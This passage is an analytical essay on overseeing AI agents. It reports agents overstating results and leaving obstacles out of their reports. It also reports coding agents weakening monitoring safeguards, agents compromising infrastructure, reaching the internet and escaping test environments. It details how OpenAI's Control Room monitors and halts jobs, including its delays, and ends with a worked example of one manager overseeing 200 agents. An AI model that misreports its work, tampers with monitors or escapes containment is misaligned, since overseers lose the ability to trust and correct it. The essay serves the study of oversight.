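Research has no bank balance, so errors in an agent's report are harder to find. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test called *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Epoch AI measured success as a share of the human method's gain:

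share = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (human result − starting result)

If the starting score were 50 and the human method reached 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would have achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so the test no longer measured their ability to invent one.

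Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had the human result to compare with. A research director who asks agents to invent a new method can judge the result only by the write-up and whatever experiments staff repeat. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar point about benchmarks, which mostly cover narrow tasks with easily verified answers. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, although they are closer to real research than most benchmarks.

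When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it found that they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

An omission like this can be harder to catch than an exaggeration. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarize the accounts of twelve plants, but one plant's file is missing, and the agent summarizes eleven without mentioning the twelfth. Every figure in the report could match its source, so the manager would have to notice that a plant was absent.

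Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This is more encouraging than Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that telling older models to avoid inaccuracies usually made their summaries worse. Naming the exact fault may help. But the added instructions are specific to Codex, so a firm that uses the same model in its own software would have to write and test its own instructions.

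Agents can also interfere with the systems that monitor them. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an incident report the company published on 20 October. This is more serious than a misleading write-up because a weakened monitor can make every later report look better than it should.

### OpenAI's halt system

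On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* recounts. Olivier (2026) adds in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an alert had failed to trigger the expected stop.

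The company has since built a central system for stopping research jobs, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how a stop takes effect:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model being trained or tested.
2. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or suspends the job at once, depending on the risk.
3. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
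4. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them for each request. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

The decision to stop may take much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that sends suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can page staff. If an employee takes ten minutes to respond, the agent runs for 635 seconds, and the 35-second delay is less than 6 per cent of that time. Being able to suspend a job automatically therefore matters more than cutting a few seconds from the delay, as long as the monitor detects the problem. Stopping a model's output also does not undo what the model has already done, such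 as sending a file to another computer.

If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, jobs lose permission to run. Under Cybersyn, by contrast, a factory kept running when its telex stopped transmitting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies reasoning similar to Control Room's to whole training runs, arguing that companies should have to document that a run is safe before continuing it. But if a monitor works normally and misses the misbehaviour, it produces no alert and the job continues, as the factory did under Cybersyn.

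OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test whether they can escape containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. These measures are sensible, but a 35-second limit describes only the end of the process. It would be more useful to measure the time from an agent's first harmful action to its last output in surprise drills.

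The Next Web estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Restrictions on one model can also shift work to others. After OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. These figures imply that total use in the jobs OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 per cent. That is acceptable if Astra was the only danger, but a dashboard that tracked Astra alone would have greatly exaggerated the slowdown in research.

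Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company handles its public services separately. A firm that buys agents from OpenAI still has to decide for itself who may stop them and how quickly.

### Legal rights to human review

The European Union has gone furthest in giving people rights against software that manages them. Its Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, and governments had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive lets only a human decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation and a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms must also assess the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

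One provision of the directive requires that the people who oversee the software have the authority to override it, and forbids the platform to dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Few of the safeguards in the OECD's survey directly address supervisors' fear of being punished for an override. But the directive binds governments, so a platform generally owes its workers these rights only once the country has passed its own law. The directive also does not help an ordinary warehouse employee who is timed by software but did not get the job through a platform.

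The EU's AI Act is broader, treating AI that employers use to hire, promote, dismiss, monitor or evaluate people as high-risk, along with some AI that assigns work. Employers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and those people must be able to override or stop the system. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so whether employers already have to comply depends on whether the delay was adopted.

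Many tools in the OECD's survey would fall outside the Act anyway, because they are not AI. A simple rule that warns anyone who packs fewer than 100 boxes an hour can have the same effect on a worker as a machine-learning model. EPRS's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, is part of a debate about wider rules, which could cover transparency and workers' data and ban collecting some kinds of information.

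These European duties mainly protect people whom software manages or judges, and they often won't cover an agent that writes code or orders stock. In the United States, public authorities have begun to take action directly against the companies that make agents. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, and was asking a court to order safeguards.

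## Arguments from the history to AI oversight, and the objections

Writers on Cybersyn usually have present-day technology in mind, and they draw very different lessons from the project. *A machine-learning software-systems approach to capture social, regulatory, governance, and climate problems* (2020) claims that Beer's design "operated very well" and calls an enhanced version the only way forward for government. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that warnings came days late and officials never worked from the operations room. More careful writers broadly agree on what Cybersyn achieved but disagree about which parts of its history matter now.

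### Algorithmic regulation and Medina's five lessons

In 2013 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that governments should regulate more like Google fights spam, by keeping the goal fixed and constantly adjusting the rules. His chapter "Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation", in *Beyond Transparency*, lists four requirements: a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement, algorithms that make adjustments as data arrive, and periodic checks that the algorithms are correct.

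Medina pointed out that Chile had tried much the same thing 40 years earlier. The government wanted more industrial output, measured production as close to real time as it could, and used software to find changes that needed action. The coup came before anyone could do much to meet O'Reilly's last requirement, checking the algorithms.

O'Reilly's examples show how much depends on the goal. A central bank, his best case, has fairly clear aims and publishes the data by which people can judge it. He also praised Uber's passenger ratings, which he thought protected customers better than any amount of government regulation. But these ratings measure what passengers think of a driver, so a system that relies on them will not detect a fall in drivers' pay. O'Reilly did want governments to test their algorithms against the original goal as well as the written rules. Such a test might have exposed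 the neglect of follow-up patients at the Bristol eye hospital, if somebody had defined the goal as saving sight.

Medina drew five lessons from Chile:

1. *The state matters.* A government can ask for technology that serves people whom the market would neglect.
2. *Older technologies have value.* Chile built a useful network from telex machines, and having room for only a few numbers made its engineers think about which ones they needed.
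3. *Decentralized control requires privacy.* Officials who see little of a factory cannot easily run it from the capital.
4. *People should be able to see inside the algorithms that regulate them.* Workers who had built the model of their own factory would have understood what the computer did with their data.
5. *Technology is only part of the system.* Putting an old procedure on a computer wastes the chance to improve the organization.

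The evidence for these lessons is uneven. The October strike supports the lesson about old technology. Medina acknowledges that the lesson about transparency is theoretical, and staff in Santiago bypassed the waiting period that was supposed to protect factories. She calls Cybersyn a thought experiment as well as a historical example, which fairly describes how she uses it in her list.

Privacy also works differently when the workers are AI agents. A manager can keep a full record of what an agent did without intruding on it the way a camera intrudes on a warehouse worker. But the record will include customers' messages and employees' instructions, so Medina's question about what data a task requires still applies.

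She ends by reversing O'Reilly's proposal that law should behave more like an algorithm. She suggests making algorithms function more like law, with public attention to how organizations develop and adopt them and institutions that protect civil rights. The European rules that give couriers an explanation and a human review are a step in that direction.

### Morozov, Espejo and Shalizi on what mattered

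Evgeny Morozov sees Cybersyn as a forerunner of today's data-driven companies. The Nation's *The Anti-Socialist Origins of Big Data* recounts his 2014 argument that Amazon's "anticipatory shipping" and services like Uber originated in Allende's project. In *The Santiago Boys*, a podcast based on more than 200 interviews, Morozov describes an "unexpected afterlife" for the Chilean engineers in Silicon Valley. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the companies learned from Chile. They had their own reasons to collect customer data.

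The Nation also linked Cybersyn to later repression by South American dictatorships. It reported that an FBI agent learned that the CIA had given computer systems and training to Chile's secret police, and presumed that Operation Condor's data bank used them. Uruguay's dictatorship used computers to classify all its citizens by "degree of dangerousness". These machines came from Washington, so the account shows what a hostile government can do with data, but not that Cybersyn made it possible.

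Morozov's later conclusions concern who supplies the technology. In Nueva Región's *Salvador Allende quiso crear una internet socialista*, he says the project was already in serious crisis before the coup and that its utopian vision failed to treat technology as a geopolitical instrument. Medina's account supports the geopolitical point. IBM cut back its Chilean operations because it feared nationalization, Burroughs did much the same, and American policy restricted imports. A company that runs its agents on another firm's model is similarly dependent on its supplier, however well it designs its dashboard.

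Espejo argues that Cybersyn's great contribution was the viable system model, and that critics who concentrate on its technology miss the point. He explains this with a diagram in which seven lines of variety leave the environment, three reach the organization and one reaches management. Most of the reduction comes from people dealing with their own problems. When a community looks after minor illnesses itself, for example, fewer cases reach the health service. Managers can also reduce variety by coercion, as he thinks both Soviet planners and modern hierarchies have done. Managers may not be able to tell the two methods apart, because they hear little from a hospital ward whether its staff have solved their problems or are afraid to report them.

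The statistician Cosma Shalizi reached a more modest conclusion in notes last updated in March 2026. He thinks that if Allende had survived and his engineers had finished the system, they would have had a pioneering dashboard. Its politics would have depended on who could see the information, who could make which decisions with it, and whom they answered to. He calls it nonsense to describe Cybersyn as decentralized planning. Fernández Salguero similarly values Cybersyn as a system of feedback and selective escalation, not as proof that anyone can optimize an economy from the centre.

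Shalizi also asks why a modern factory would send its figures to a capital, since Cyberstride would now run on a phone and every manager could have a copy. Central collection would make sense only if the centre could use the combined data for something no factory could do alone, such as tracing how a shortage in one industry will affect others. Any dashboard could usefully be put to the same test, and Espejo should welcome it because he wants most problems solved locally.

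### Beer's model applied to AI agents

Several authors now use Beer's five functions to design or criticize systems of AI agents. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that current models are strong at the work itself (System One) but weak in the functions that coordinate it, regulate it and give it purpose. They distinguish capability from governability, since a company could have a model that outperforms its staff and still be too slow to control it or too commercially exposed to pause it. They also see incident reports and emergency stops as versions of Beer's alarm signals, which fail if they get lost among routine reports.

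Kellogg built two agents before he came across Beer's model, which he uses in *Viable Systems* (2026) to explain how they work. One of them, Strix, records its own "wins" in a file, and the last seven days of wins go back into its memory as a kind of artificial pleasure signal. Kellogg wanted a signal that did not always come from him, but an agent can easily game a signal it writes for itself. He trusts the activity logs more because, he writes, they show whether an agent is honest, whereas its stored values may only describe it that way.

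*The Viable System Model and Multi Scale Agency* uses a simulation to illustrate why coordination needs its own function. Two teams each respond to three-week-old information about the other and overcorrect by 5 per cent. The swings between them grow, even though neither team has made a mistake that its own supervisor could find. The swings settle down when both teams work from a shared, smoothed schedule.

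The most detailed proposal comes from Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, who turn Ashby's law into a condition for deploying agents:

human variety × G ≥ agents' variety

G is the amplification that people get from tools such as automatic triage and summaries. A company should refuse to deploy agents if the condition fails at the busiest moment. It is hard to count how many separate responses the agents' actions require. Two hundred agents can do an astronomical number of things, but most of these don't need their own response, just as a tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of bite. A summary might also appear to raise G by letting one person cover more agents, while removing information that person needs.

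Their version in bits does not work as a test at all:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

H(O) is the variety of the oversight and H(A) is the variety of the agents. The right-hand side is the information that the oversight carries about the agents, which can never exceed H(O). Every possible system of oversight therefore meets the condition, including one that ignores the agents.

Their treatment of errors that spread is more useful. If each failure causes *k* others on average, the expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. In their invented example, one agent mistakes a harmless login for a stolen password and records this in shared memory. Other agents read it and lock accounts, and staff receive thousands of plausible tickets while the dashboard shows every agent as healthy. A display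 with one light per agent shows none of the 19,900 pairs that 200 agents form.

Telukunta and colleagues also want severe alarms to go straight to an accountable executive. In Cybersyn's plan, an alarm climbed one level each time a deadline passed, so their version is faster but gives people at the bottom less protection. Belshaw's *FIELD STATION as a viable system* includes a similar channel that skips levels in a plan for his own small firm. None of these authors compares an organization built on Beer's model with one built differently, so its value for AI agents is still a matter of argument.

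### The argument, premise by premise

Medina, Espejo and Shalizi don't state a joint argument about AI agents, but their conclusions suggest one:

1. The people in charge acted on filtered reports.
2. The damaging failures came largely from the choice of filter, from incentives and from authority, and not from a lack of computing power.
3. Organizations that run on AI agents share those features.
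4. More capable AI will therefore not by itself make such organizations governable.

The people in charge acted on filtered reports, but so did DuPont's executives for 50 years, apparently to their satisfaction. Large organizations filter reports, which explains why a failure could stay hidden but not why it happened.

Whether computing power was to blame varies from case to case:

| Failure | Main cause | Would more computing power have helped? |
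|---|---|---|
| Cyberstride's late warnings | A long queue for one computer | Yes, although managers also disliked reporting |
| The unbuilt Soviet network | Rivalry between ministries | Partly, since computers were scarce |
| The low official count of enemy forces in 1967 | Headquarters controlled the total | No |
| Inflated truck claims in Laos | Nobody could inspect the wrecks | Very little |
| The strike on the school at Minab | An old database entry | Possibly, by linking an analyst's correction to it |
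| Lost sight among Bristol eye patients | A target that covered only new patients | No |

The table supports the premise for most of the worst failures. However, Cyberstride was too slow, and the truck claims came partly from a lack of evidence, which is a different problem from a badly chosen filter or a dishonest report.

Like the earlier cybernetic projects, AI-run organizations need to filter information, because nobody can read everything that hundreds of agents produce. The comparison is more mixed for authority. A company can stop an agent more easily than Allende's officials could make a factory send its figures. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, given the decisions available to it. An engineer may be able to stop 200 agents with one command, but has much less control if a director must first approve it on a Sunday night.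 The comparison is weakest for incentives, since agents do not want promotion.

The conclusion is only that capability is not enough. Better AI could still help a great deal. Several objections suggest that capability might itself remove the problems of filtering, incentives and authority, which would make the conclusion wrong.

### What language models can recover

The punched card that carried a hamlet's grades to Saigon had no room for an explanation that lacked a code. A language model could read every adviser's notes, compare them with last month's and answer a general's follow-up questions. Ashby pointed out that no processing can separate two states once a filter has merged them, but this does not apply if the company keeps the raw material. The model might also have connected the analyst's 2019 note about Minab with the target list. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education*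 (2025) is similarly hopeful about universities and expects AI assistance with judging research quality to absorb variety that now overloads staff.

One reply is that the older filters were often a choice. If advisers had written 100 words on each of 11,355 hamlets, one officer could have read them all in about 79 hours, or two working weeks, and headquarters could have assigned several officers to the task. A model also cannot recover what nobody recorded, such as the spare capacity a Soviet manager kept to himself. And a general still has to suspect something before asking the model about it.

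These replies narrow the objection but do not defeat it. An officer who had read 11,355 notes could not have remembered them well enough to spot a pattern across 40 districts, but a good model probably could. The history is therefore a poor guide to what overseers can now find out from information in an organization's files.

### Reruns, audits and careers

Engineers can give an AI agent the same task a thousand times, change one fact and see what it does differently, whereas nobody could rerun the Tet offensive with an honest estimate of enemy strength. Engineers can also read the agent's logs, but Westmoreland's officers explained themselves mostly under oath, 17 years later.

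Reruns have limits too. If an agent hides a problem once in 1,000 runs, engineers need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A rerun also repeats the agent's choices without repeating their effects on customers or markets. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of oversight for agents that keep producing new behaviour, and that any measurement needs a decision rule and an intervention.

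The auditor may also share the agent's faults. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who the auditor works for, how far its AI components differ from those of the system under audit, and how strong an adversary the evidence could withstand. A company that checks its agents with the same model on its own servers would score badly. Even top grades would not show that the auditor had asked the right questions. Still, faults that recur often enough to reproduce are far easier to investigate in software than in a chain of command, and nothing in the history refutes that.

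AI agents also lack the careers and bonuses that gave American officers and Soviet managers reasons to mislead their superiors, and a developer who finds an agent exaggerating can retrain it.

But training can create some of the same pressures as a career. If the people or programs that score an agent's work reward reports of success, training will favour agents that report success. OpenAI's agents sometimes left obstacles out of their reports although they had no promotion to gain. The people around the agents also have careers, and a manager who has promised the board a saving may not want to learn that a tenth of the work is wrong. This answers the objection for the people, but for the agents it shows only that a similar problem can arise. The Vietnam records cannot show how large that problem will be or how well retraining will fix it.

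### Chosen failures and an interrupted project

Historians write about the Vietnam War's statistics because the war went badly. Suppose that 5 per cent of reporting systems fail disastrously, and that these are 20 times as likely as other systems to have a book written about them. Failures would then make up 51 per cent of the systems with books about them. The same selection problem affects the finding by Telukunta and colleagues that 82 per cent of documented agent failures involved more than one layer of their framework. Without a sample of agents that worked, nobody can say whether entanglement between layers causes failure or is normal.

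Some clear cases in which control failed despite adequate computing power are enough to show that capability is not sufficient, and the 1967 dispute over enemy strength is one. But these cases cannot establish how often such systems fail, or that they usually do. The Indian textile plants and the Swedish screening trial show that measurement and automation can work well.

Cybersyn raises a further difficulty because a military coup ended it before its builders had finished. Its defenders can say that they had less than two years, in a country with a failing economy that faced a hostile superpower. Some of its problems were plain before the coup, but nobody can know whether the builders would have corrected them given another five years, so Espejo's belief in the underlying model remains untested in Chile. The general argument does not depend on Cybersyn, since the hamlet ratings ran for seven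 years and the English targets operated in peacetime.

### One manager and 200 agents

Suppose a manager oversees 200 AI agents, each of which completes one task a day. A daily summary condenses their reports. Today four tasks have failed, and the agents' reports do not mention it. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The manager cannot learn about the four failures from the summary alone, however well written it is, because its source material omits them.

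Now the manager also picks ten tasks at random and examines the raw work. The chance of finding at least one failure is one minus the chance that all four are among the 190 tasks left unexamined:

1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197) ≈ 0.19

The chance of finding at least one failure in a day is 19 per cent. If four new failures occur every day, the chance of having found at least one rises to 64 per cent after five days and passes 95 per cent after 15. By then there have been 60 failures, and the manager should expect to have found three. Random inspection is therefore a good way to learn that a problem exists, but it misses most instances. These figures assume that the manager recognizes every failure they examine. If the manager misses half of them, as students did with rare cancer cells, the daily chance falls to about 10 per cent. Even with perfect recognition, the manager would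 have to examine 105 of the 200 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure on a single day.

A separate reporting channel lets the people who receive the work complain directly to the manager. If four failures occur in a day and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of producing a complaint that day, the chance of at least one complaint is 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). But if all four have the same cause and recipients notice either all of them or none, the chance is only 30 per cent. The same applies to a second AI that reads the logs, so it matters whether that AI runs on the same model as the agents.

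A fixed period for local correction saves the manager time that can go to inspections, but it cannot itself reveal a concealed failure, since nobody has reported one. Suppose that 20 agents a day report ordinary problems, each of which would take the manager 15 minutes. If the agents and their teams get four hours to fix these first, and succeed with 16, the manager saves four hours, enough for 12 more inspections at 20 minutes each.

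| What the manager has | Chance of learning of a concealed failure that day | The same, if recipients notice all four or none |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0% | 0% |
| Plus 10 random inspections | 19% | 19% |
| Plus a separate channel | 80% | 43% |
| Plus local correction, with the time spent on 12 more inspections | 85% | 56% |

The waiting period would let an agent that is sending money to the wrong account continue for four more hours, so alerts about such problems should skip the wait. For other problems, the software should record each one that a team corrects and stop anyone from forwarding alerts early, as Cybersyn's staff did.
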